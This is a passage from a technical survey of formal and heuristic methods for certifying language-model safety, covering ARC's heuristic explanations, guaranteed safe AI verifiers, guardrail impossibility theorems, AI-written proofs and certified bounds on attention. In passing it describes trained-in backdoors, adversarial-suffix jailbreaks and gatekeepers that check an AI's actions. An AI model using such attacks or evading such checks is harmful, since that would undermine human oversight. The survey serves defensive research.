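ARC proposes replacing the proof with a heuristic explanation, which starts from the assumption that a network has no hidden structure, accounts for any structure that someone has pointed out, and produces a best guess. For π, this means treating the digits as random and estimating that a tenth of them are zeros, then revising the estimate if someone finds a pattern. For the transformer that finds the largest number, Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation that roughly follows one of the formal proofs but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds.

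An estimate with no guarantee needs some other test of quality. ARC uses surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the bits of surprise that remain once it is given. Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin that lands heads, for a total of 256 bits. The observation that the final gate is an OR takes one bit to state. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256·log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. Noticing further patterns reduces the total.

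| Structure pointed out so far | Bits to state it | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation amounts to a proof because it shows that one half of the circuit computes the exact negation of the other, so their OR is always TRUE. The earlier explanations are only partial and would apply equally well to a circuit that sometimes outputs FALSE.

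A heuristic explanation lacks the soundness of a proof. In the example with 400 interactions, a particular input might push all of them in the same direction, and an attacker would look for that input. Someone could also train the network to have a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. ARC hopes to deal with backdoors by fitting the explanation while the model trains, using gradient descent to tune the explanation's parameters to reduce the total surprise. This could make hidden structure harder to miss, but it would not prove that none remains.

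In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton discusses the underlying conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as sampling can. Such an algorithm would be most useful for rare harms, where sampling is least efficient.

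ARC has since shown such an advantage for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates the average loss of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain feed-forward networks, without running them on any samples. For wide networks, the method is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in tests. But the result applies at initialization, when the weights are random. Random weights are the easiest case for a method that assumes a lack of structure, and training adds structure that a heuristic explanation would have to account for.

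ARC still intends to apply its work to trained models. In *Returning to ARC*, its new executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" and plans to spend six months finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and address misalignment. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious program that would first check which assumptions hold in real models. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it began work on heuristic explanations. For now, the agenda gives developers no alternative to certificates for a preference-tuned chatbot.

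### Checking actions against a model of the world

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI keep the strict standard of proof but mostly apply it outside the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes an architecture with three parts: a world model that describes what could follow from an AI's output, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that checks the output against both before the output takes effect. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* summarizes and defends the proposal.

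Suppose an AI controls a heater in a chemical plant, and the specification requires the temperature to stay below 50 degrees. The temperature is now 30. For a heater setting of a, the world model predicts a temperature within 2 degrees of 30 + 3a. If the AI proposes a setting of 5, the temperature could end up anywhere from 43 to 47, so the verifier allows it. At a setting of 6, the temperature could reach 50, so the verifier blocks it. The verifier never examines the network that proposed the setting, so the network can be any size.

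Ammann asks for a world model that soundly overapproximates reality, which applies the logic of relaxation to the environment. The model must include everything that could happen but may also include things that couldn't, so it doesn't need to specify the exact state of the plant. The verifier can also limit its check to the near future. In one design, a sophisticated controller stays in charge only while the verifier can show that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. The backup also takes over if a monitor detects that the real temperature has departed from the model's predictions.

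Steve Omohundro, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, concedes that bounding the internals of a transformer is unlikely to be practical. He would have the AI submit a proof with each design or action, for a simple gatekeeper to check. The AI could use any method to find the solution, because the gatekeeper only needs to check the proof.

This is a good reason not to certify a network that acts only through a narrow, well-understood interface. It is a weaker reason for a chatbot, whose main output is text that people read. To check a chatbot's answer this way, a verifier would need a world model that covers what readers might do with the answer. Someone who wants a guarantee about the text itself still has to work with the network, its output probabilities or a filter.

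### Impossibility theorems about guardrails

Two recent theorems do not rule out reliable gatekeepers, though they may seem to. The first concerns programs that an AI writes and a gatekeeper inspects before they run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. More generally, a program can simulate any other program and misbehave only if the simulation halts. A set of rules that certified every safe program and no unsafe one would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable.

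A gatekeeper can still refuse every program that comes without a proof, as Omohundro suggests, although this means refusing some safe ones. In Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction came from programs built to exploit it rather than from typical ones. The theorem also depends on allowing programs that may run forever. A time limit makes every such rule checkable, but a checker that is always correct must spend nearly the whole limit on some programs. A language model with a maximum prompt and response length performs a limited number of operations, so the theorem doesn't rule out certificates about it, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce them.

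The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced the other theorem in June 2026. According to NIST, a mathematical proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If that were so, nobody could certify a guardrail against all attacks. But the proof, which appears in Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, establishes something different. It adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and runs as follows:

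1. Take a prompt x that the policy already blocks. Let T be the statement that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many blocked prompts. T is therefore true for some of them.
3. Suppose that a checker could verify a proof of T for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output that prompt.
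4. The length of this search program grows only with the logarithm of n. For large n it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify T for any blocked prompt.

The unprovable truth is about how long a program must be to print a prompt that the guardrail already blocks, not about harmful prompts that get through. Vassilev states after the theorem that some prompts will evade any policy, but does not derive this claim from the theorem. The claim cannot follow from it, because the same argument applies to a policy that blocks every prompt, which no prompt can evade. Such a policy would be useless, but the theorem does not require the policy to be useful. The version for systems with a limited prompt length also concerns the lengths of programs and has the same gap.

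The theorem is not evidence against certificates. Jailbreaks are still a serious problem, and Vassilev's advice to keep searching for them, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from failures is sensible even without the theorem.

### Doubts about the specification and the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof about the physical world is really a proof about a simplified model of it. One example that Ammann quotes is the Perseverance lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

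Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software on randomly generated inputs, and supports formal verification as one method among several. Hatfield-Dodds argues that guaranteed safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why.

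Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Omohundro answers that the machine would only have to prove that the sequence is on a list of approved ones, which a biosafety board might draw up. Such a proof is feasible and could stop an AI from ordering an unapproved sequence. But the board would still have to make the hard judgment about which sequences are harmless, and the proof could not detect the board's mistakes.

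Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit enough for outsiders to inspect. A simple model can also be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation, using three extra springs to model the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, and the robot could beat most human players. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound. The example shows only that a simple model can work well, which is a lower standard than soundness. A monitor can compensate for some of the model's errors if it detects them before any harm occurs and a safe fallback exists.

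This criticism applies only partly to convex relaxation, because a certificate covers just the network's inputs and outputs and so needs no world model. The doubt about specifications still applies, because a ball around a text's embeddings is a poor match for the text's real rewordings, and many harmful behaviors are hard to specify.

Hatfield-Dodds has two further objections that apply directly to proofs about networks. One is that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal tools. The other is that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a proof that treats them as real numbers is irrelevant to the model that actually runs. The warning about precision is fair, but verifiers can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up by enough to cover the error. The bounds stay sound but become somewhat looser, and the looseness accumulates over many layers.

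### What AI provers change

With AI, formal proofs take much less work to write. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. A small, trusted proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

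A month later, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Gross and Agrawal, two of the researchers behind the compact proofs, co-wrote the Anthropic report.

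Anthropic turned existing tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs and the proof checker Rocq verified them within a few weeks. According to the Russian site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 instructions. OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

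These worst-case proofs about programs cover more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible files under 64 megabytes, far more than the number of prompts that fit in a typical language model's context. The number of inputs alone therefore doesn't make such a proof infeasible. It helps that programmers write code to work for a reason. For instance, a loop that copies data may keep a counter that never exceeds the size of the buffer, and this one fact covers every input. When a program had a bug, Claude could change the code until the property became true. The weights of a trained network come with no such reasons for working, and ARC doubts that short proofs are possible without them.

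The same tools could verify much of the software around a language model, such as the code that runs the network or a filter that blocks dangerous commands. This would support the guaranteed safe AI program, whose gatekeepers are ordinary software. But a proof that the code computes a transformer's equations correctly would not show what those equations produce with a particular set of weights.

Automating proof search can save a lot of labor in proofs about the network itself. An AI prover could improve on the frontier that Gross and colleagues found by hand by looking for tighter relaxations, or for facts about a specific network that shorten its proof. This weakens any argument based on how far human experts have got, including Hatfield-Dodds's remark about how large a model formal tools can handle.

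Preference tuning can leave unwanted responses possible, and no proof can show that a model never produces a response it can produce. Some true properties may also lack a short proof. Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete, so some true properties of these networks have no proof of manageable length unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt. Hardness results for attention raise the same concern about transformers. Better search methods would not help where no short proof exists. These results describe the worst networks, however, so a particular model could still be easier to verify.

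Even if proofs become easier to find, someone still has to write the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to construct, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The OSS-Fuzz proofs, for example, assume a single-threaded program running on models of a RISC-V processor and Linux, and they don't rule out other kinds of bugs. Engineers can narrow some of these gaps. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers the behavior of a complete program compiled for x86, a type of processor far more widely used than RISC-V.

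AI can also draft specifications and world models, and Ammann expects this to extend formal methods to more complex systems. But a proof checker cannot detect when a specification fails to capture what people meant. The OSS-Fuzz project largely avoided this difficulty because developers had already written the tests and nearly everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash. To prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous advice, a developer would first have to define dangerous advice precisely enough for a verifier to check.

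## How loose the bounds become with depth and model size

The four views differ first on how quickly certified bounds loosen as a network grows. Researchers working on tighter relaxations expect their gains to carry over to larger models. Most of the others expect the bounds to become vacuous long before a network reaches the size of a chatbot.

### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which research groups run their verifiers on shared problems under a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list the networks from the 2025 round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, slightly more than GPT-2 small's 124 million. The benchmark built to test attention used vision transformers, which classify images, with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.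 Because transformers are hard to verify, its designers deliberately limited them to two or three layers and three attention heads. The one text benchmark used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

The 2026 round used these benchmarks again, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won both rounds. The table shows how it did on four of the benchmarks.

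| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Tasks | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The text classifiers receive each sentence as 30 numbers computed by a separate language model, which lies outside the proof.

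Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample, so the benchmark would not expose false proofs. ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so 123 is the safer figure. The designers had also removed images that a basic CROWN-like verifier could certify easily, so 123 out of 200 is a better result than it looks, although each pixel could change by only 1/255 of its range.

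Parameter count predicts difficulty poorly because multiplication by fixed weights adds no error. The relaxation adds error only at nonlinear operations whose inputs vary, and at a ReLU only if the neuron is unstable. In the standard VGG-16 design, about 124 million of the parameters belong to the last three layers, which contain 8,192 ReLUs. Some of the VGG-16 tasks change a single pixel, which can affect at most 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer.

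Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, provides more direct evidence. It rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, and the rewritten network is harder to verify. Attention has no equivalent of a stable neuron. If all the tokens vary, so do all the scores, exponentials and products in every head, and none of these operations becomes linear.

### Why a varying query makes attention hard

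*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) examines how close a certificate for a single attention head can come to the true worst case. The head's weights are fixed, and each token's vector can vary within a ball or a box. The certificate bounds the head's output along one chosen direction, such as the direction that raises one token's logit relative to another's. If h_j is the component of the value vector at position j along that direction, then the output along it is the attention-weighted average of the h_j.

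The main obstacle is the attention score, which is a product of a query and a key that can both vary. The softmax is less of a problem. When the values are fixed and each score varies independently within an interval, Vertex-Softmax finds the exact worst case by sorting.

Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens in boxes, by encoding the maximum cut problem in a single score. That problem asks how to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In outline, the key gets a coordinate uᵢ for each node and the query gets a coordinate vₑ for each edge, all between −1 and 1. The head's weights make the score equal to the sum, over all edges e joining nodes i and j, of

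vₑ(uᵢ − uⱼ).

The score reaches its maximum when every coordinate is 1 or −1, which splits the nodes into two groups. Each edge between the groups adds 2 to the score and each edge within a group adds nothing, so the highest score is twice the maximum cut. For a triangle it is 4, because a split can cut at most two of the three edges. The head's output rises with this score, so an efficient method that always found the worst case would also solve maximum cut.

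Ataei proves that approximation can also be hard: for heads of this kind whose score ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. Both theorems concern tokens in boxes and heads designed to be difficult. The complexity for balls with several keys is still open, and trained heads may be much easier than the constructed ones.

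### Two cases with exact solutions

If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token. The output is the same kind of ratio as in Vertex-Softmax, except that the values can now vary along with the scores. With scores s₁ to sₙ, it exceeds a number λ exactly when

e^(s₁)·(h₁ − λ) + … + e^(sₙ)·(hₙ − λ) > 0.

Each term involves a single token, so a verifier can maximize the terms separately. The sum of these maxima falls as λ rises, and the worst case is the λ at which the sum reaches zero. A simple numerical search finds this λ to any desired accuracy.

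Suppose an attention head has two keys. The first has score and value fixed at 0. The second has score t and value 1 − t, with t between −1 and 1, so the head attends to it more as its value falls. The head's output is at most λ if −λ + eᵗ(1 − t − λ) ≤ 0 for every t in that range. The left side is largest at t = −λ, where it equals e^(−λ) − λ. The largest possible output therefore satisfies e^(−λ) = λ, which gives about 0.567. A verifier that bounded the score and the value separately would multiply the highest attention weight, 0.731, by the highest value, 2, and get a bound of 1.46.

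The same method gives exact answers for word substitutions when each token has a list of candidates. The verifier fixes each candidate for the query in turn and then treats the keys separately. With 20 tokens and ten candidates for each, it computes about 2,000 scores instead of checking 10²⁰ combinations. This works directly for a head in the first layer, where the vector at each position depends on one token. In later layers, each vector also depends on earlier tokens, so separate lists no longer describe the possible inputs.

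### Keeping scores and values together

For a varying query, Ataei uses a relaxation that keeps the connection between a token's score and its value. Like the semidefinite method of Raghunathan and colleagues, it arranges the products of unknowns in a matrix, where the unknowns are the attention weights and the changes to the tokens. Each score is linear in the matrix entries because they include the products of query changes and key changes. The output is also linear in the entries because they include the products of attention weights and token changes. In the two-key example, one entry stands for the product of t and the second key's weight, and the constraints on that entry limit how far the relaxation can pair a high weight with a high value.

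The softmax requires each attention weight to equal the exponential of its logarithm. This equality combines two inequalities. The first, that the weight is at least the exponential, describes a convex region that solvers can handle exactly as part of a set called the exponential cone. The second, that the weight is at most the exponential, is not convex, so the relaxation replaces the curve with a chord. The result is a conic program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

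Ataei proves that this certificate has second-order accuracy. If ρ is the largest change allowed to a token, the gap is at most a constant times ρ² for small ρ. The constant depends on the head's weights and the size of its inputs, but not explicitly on the number of tokens. The output moves in proportion to ρ, so a first-order method, whose gap also shrinks in proportion to ρ, overestimates the movement by about the same fraction however small the change is. With a second-order method, halving ρ cuts the gap to a quarter and so halves that fraction.

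This accuracy depends on a constraint that limits the variance of each attention weight within its interval. When Ataei weakened this constraint in tests on artificial heads, the gaps shrank at close to a first-order rate. Another example shows that the full relaxation's gap can be as large as a constant times ρ², so a better analysis could not improve the order.

### Measurements on GPT-2 small

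Ataei tested the certificate on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using five prompts. The vector of every token a head reads, including the query, could move by a set percentage of its length. The table covers heads reading from the fifth token of each prompt. It shows the median gap between the upper bound and the highest output a search found, as a fraction of the output's full range of movement.

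| Largest change per token | IBP | CROWN | CROWN with tuned slopes | First-order certificate | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.213 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

At 1%, the CROWN bound overshot by more than twice the distance the output can move, and the conic bound overshot by about a tenth of that distance. The conic bound was tighter than CROWN's in every case tested. Most of CROWN's looseness on these heads therefore comes from the method and would not be evidence that the model is fragile.

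The first-order certificate is a simpler method from the same paper. It gives each key its highest possible value and finds the worst attention pattern that the score limits allow. At 1%, its median gap was an eighth of CROWN's. Once the score limits are known, it is very fast, even for a million keys.

With the query fixed, Ataei could compare the bounds with exact worst cases, and the median gaps at 1% were 0.113 for CROWN and 0.022 for the conic certificate. Computing the exact solution took a median of 0.13 seconds, so a relaxation is unnecessary in this case.

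These results cover only very small changes, whereas replacing one word with another usually moves a token's vector by much more than 1%. Attention in GPT-2 is also sensitive, and at 1% the upper and lower bounds on a head's least certain attention weight typically differed by a factor of about 14. Second-order accuracy is most useful for changes below about 0.4%. Longer contexts also loosen the bounds. The median gap at 1% was 0.135 across heads reading from the fifth, ninth and thirteenth tokens.

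The conic certificate is also slow. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, and the version with tuned slopes took less than a second. On four processor threads, the conic program took a median of 22 seconds at the fifth token, 115 at the ninth and 382 at the thirteenth. Checking one direction for each of the 144 heads at the thirteenth token would take about 15 hours. The time grows roughly with the cube of the number of tokens, so a single head at the thousandth token would take more than five years. Ataei describes a sparser version that keeps the second-order guarantee and grows only linearly with the context, but has not measured how much looser it is.

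### Adding up maxima that cannot occur together

Ataei also explains why bounding one operation at a time gives such loose bounds. Consider a point (x, y) that lies at most 1 from the origin. The sum x² + y² cannot exceed 1, but a verifier that bounds the squares separately allows 1 for each and gets 2. Choosing different lines to bound the squares does not help, because any straight line that lies above x² at both −1 and 1 has a height of at least 1 at x = 0. The same holds for y, so the bound on the sum is still at least 2. This is consistent with the tests on GPT-2 heads, where up to 500 steps of slope tuning had almost no further effect.

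Layer normalization has the same problem in many more dimensions. GPT-2 applies it before each attention layer, dividing a vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates. The variance is the average square of the coordinates after subtracting their mean. In GPT-2 small, the vector has 768 coordinates. If it changes by at most ρ in length, the second-order part of the change in variance is at most ρ²/768. Bounding each coordinate's square separately gives 767ρ²/768, which is 767 times as large.

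That factor grows with the model's width. Llama-3.3-70B is 8,192 coordinates wide and its normalization doesn't subtract the mean, so the same reasoning gives a factor of 8,192. The competition's vision transformers avoid the issue because their designers replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which uses constants fixed after training. A verifier for an ordinary language model can't make that substitution without changing the model, but it could tighten the bounds by relaxing the whole normalization step jointly.

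To see how such losses add up, Ataei perturbed one token at the input of a GPT-2 layer and followed the effect to the queries, keys and values of a head in the next layer. Subtracting the linear approximation at the original input leaves all the nonlinear effects. Across 132 combinations of layers, heads and perturbation sizes, the sum of the separate maxima exceeded the largest possible second-order effect by a median factor of 140, with a range of 33 to 722.

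The separate maxima occur in different directions, as with x² and y², which loosens the bound by a factor of about 11. Another factor of about 14 comes mainly from bounding each operation separately, which prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling. For changes of up to 0.1%, CROWN's actual bounds on the remainder were 1.3 to 2.3 times the sum of the separate maxima.

The factor of 140 shows how much a relaxation could gain by treating a layer's operations jointly. This agrees with what Salman and colleagues found for ReLU networks. A bound on the layer's whole output would be less than 140 times too large, because the remainder is a small part of the total movement when the perturbation is small.

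### How losses compound over layers

No one has yet measured how the conic certificate's gap grows through a whole network, and Ataei leaves this to future work, so the table below is only an illustration. It assumes that every layer makes the range of possible values too wide by the same factor. If a bound overshoots by a fraction g of the true range at each end, that factor is 1 + 2g. The table uses the single-head gaps above for g. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and Llama-3.3-70B has 80.

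| Method and change per token | Factor per layer | After 12 layers | After 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conic, 0.1% | 1.02 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| CROWN, 0.1% | 1.17 | 6.3 | 220,000 |
| Conic, 1% | 1.20 | 8.6 | 1.7 million |
| CROWN, 1% | 5.34 | 540 million | 10⁵⁸ |

Real networks depart from this assumption in ways that could make the bounds either tighter or looser. Each layer adds its result to its input, and a verifier can carry the input forward without loss, so the error in each layer's result may affect only part of the total. But a range that is too wide at one layer also acts as a larger perturbation at the next, and every method is looser for larger perturbations.

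For the final range to be at most twice as wide as the true range, each layer could loosen the bounds by no more than about 6% in a 12-layer model and 0.9% in an 80-layer one. If certified radii kept shrinking 2.5-fold per layer, as in the Yelp experiments of Shi and colleagues, a 12-layer model's radius would be about 24,000 times smaller than a one-layer model's. Some of this shrinkage may occur because deeper networks are themselves more sensitive to input changes.

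Second-order accuracy makes useful certificates more likely for very small input sets. A range 4.4 times too wide after 80 layers could still support one if the model's margin were large. But a set that lets each token move by only 0.1% probably contains no text except the original prompt.

### Branch and bound as a remedy

In small networks, splitting the input set recovers much of the lost precision. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, used CROWN with tuned slopes but no splitting. It proved 161 properties of the text classifiers, compared with 418 for α,β-CROWN. On a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139.

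Even for image classifiers, splitting can take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks, trained to be certifiable, on which α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 tasks within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Widening the network raised the share of unfinished tasks from 6.6% to 14.3% for one type of classifier, but made almost no difference for another type that was trained for larger perturbations.

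For attention, Ataei splits the range of one score at a time. With 24 conic programs per head, this reduced the median gap between the upper bound and the highest output found from 8.7% to 2.0% of the output's range, for changes of 1% on one prompt. On 72 of the heads, choosing splits by a rule based on the theoretical error bound left a gap of 1.3%, compared with 2.9% when splitting the score with the largest softmax error.

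A whole model has far more places to split. For a 1,000-token prompt, GPT-2 small computes about 72 million attention scores, and splitting the ranges of just 100 of them in two would produce about 10³⁰ pieces to check. Splitting the inputs instead works well for the image generators in the competition, which have five inputs, but a 20-token prompt to GPT-2 small has 15,360 embedding coordinates. Branch and bound can therefore tighten the bounds enough to certify a model when a few scores cause most of the looseness, but not when the looseness is spread over millions of operations.

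Writing a good verifier has become much easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 main-track tasks, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. On the vision transformers it proved 111 of 200, slightly fewer than the winner, so faster engineering has not yet solved the difficulty with attention.

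### Exact proofs and low-precision models

Rounding errors in the verifier can produce false certificates. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, Ataei found that the solver's reported bound fell below an achievable value in 230 of 60,154 cases. The errors were at most 0.00066, but any such error makes the certificate unsound. Ataei therefore corrects the solver's approximate dual solution and adds an allowance for rounding, which raised the bound on GPT-2 by a median of only 0.0000002.

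The other source of error is the model itself, because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, its computed outputs depend on the software and even on the order of operations. They therefore needed rules for counterexamples that lie almost exactly on the boundary of a property. They ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, they accepted the answer but did not let it overturn another verifier's proof. They acknowledge that any such rule depends on the implementation.

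Companies often serve language models at much lower precision. A verifier can handle weights stored in 8 or 4 bits by analyzing the rounded values. Intermediate values are harder to handle because their rounding errors depend on the input. The widely used 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. A worst-case proof would have to allow a stored vector to move by up to 0.4% of its length even if the prompt stayed the same. That is four times the smallest perturbation in the GPT-2 tests, and rounding happens many times in every layer.

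Rounding errors are typically smaller than the worst case and partly cancel, but a worst-case proof cannot rely on this. A verifier could try to model each rounding step exactly, but the order of additions can change with the hardware and with the number of requests processed together. A company could serve the certified model at higher precision with a fixed order of operations, which would cost more. If a certificate has a large margin, a generous allowance for rounding might be enough.

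### What result would settle the dispute

The most informative experiment would measure how much the bounds loosen with depth. Researchers could take GPT-2 small with its original layer normalization, bound the range of a logit margin after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 layers, and compare each certified range with the widest range a strong attack could find. The input set should allow synonyms at many positions at once, because a developer could check every single-word change by running the model, and almost any method would succeed on a small enough ball.

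If the certified range after 12 layers were no more than about twice the range found by the attack, the case for tighter relaxations would be much stronger. It would then matter whether the loss of tightness per layer was small enough for 80 layers. If a method that treated whole layers jointly still lost 20% per layer, better bounds on individual operations would not be enough for large models. A large gap could also mean that the attack had missed the worst case, so the experiment would need to compute the exact range wherever feasible. A hardness theorem could rule out relaxations only if it covered trained networks, and the existing theorems do not.

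## Which prompts and behaviors can be specified

Even a verifier with no relaxation gap needs a specification, meaning a set of inputs and a condition on the output, both in mathematical form. Researchers who verify image classifiers settled early on the requirement that small changes to the pixels must not alter the label. Text has no such convention. Groups that tighten relaxations mostly use balls around embeddings, which suit their methods, while groups that certify guardrails or outputs use other input sets, partly to avoid those balls. Critics of worst-case proofs doubt that anyone can specify mathematically the behaviors that matter most.

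### Describing a set of prompts

Finding a neighborhood of texts that is both meaningful and easy to compute with is an open problem, according to Kezins and colleagues. The main candidates so far fail in different ways.

| Input set | What it contains | Number of real prompts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around the embeddings | Every point within a set distance of the prompt | Often just one | Most paraphrases |
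| Substitution list | Every combination of approved replacement words | 10²⁰ for 20 words with ten candidates each | Added, deleted or reordered words |
| Free suffix | The prompt followed by any 20 tokens | About 10⁹⁴ for GPT-2 | Changes to the request itself |

A ball is the easiest of these for a verifier to handle because it is already convex. But distance between embeddings is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "increase" and "decrease", so a ball wide enough to include a word's synonym may also include its opposite. Distance is also measured position by position. Adding "please" at the start shifts every later word by one, which can put the new prompt far outside the ball even though the request is the same.

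*NLP Verification* (2024) calls this mismatch the embedding gap. One of its examples is a classifier that should recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. Suppose a verifier proves that the classifier gives this label throughout a region of sentence embeddings. If the embedding function also maps an unrelated sentence into that region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel that sentence. Such sentences are hard to check for because the embedding function has no inverse to turn the region back into text.

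People can read a substitution list and correct it, but whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Stop" can replace "kill" in a question about a computer process but not in one about a person. A list that treats each word separately also permits combinations of substitutions that nobody has checked. Some synonyms use more tokens than the words they replace, which shifts the rest of the prompt. Attackers also have no reason to restrict themselves to synonyms.

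A free suffix matches a known attack, in which a program searches for tokens that make a model comply when appended to a harmful request. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-token suffixes. The harmful request stays in the prompt word for word, so nobody has to judge whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning. However, 20 tokens can change what the user wants. If the suffix asks the model to explain why the request is dangerous, a refusal may be the wrong response, so a specification that requires refusal for every suffix is slightly too strict.

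### Points that no prompt can produce

Convex relaxation needs a convex input set, and a list of tokens is not convex. The smallest convex set containing the tokens' embeddings is their convex hull, which also includes every weighted average of them. If the list contains "cake" and "bomb", for example, the hull includes the point halfway between their embeddings. No prompt can produce that point, because the model's embedding table returns only its 50,257 stored vectors.

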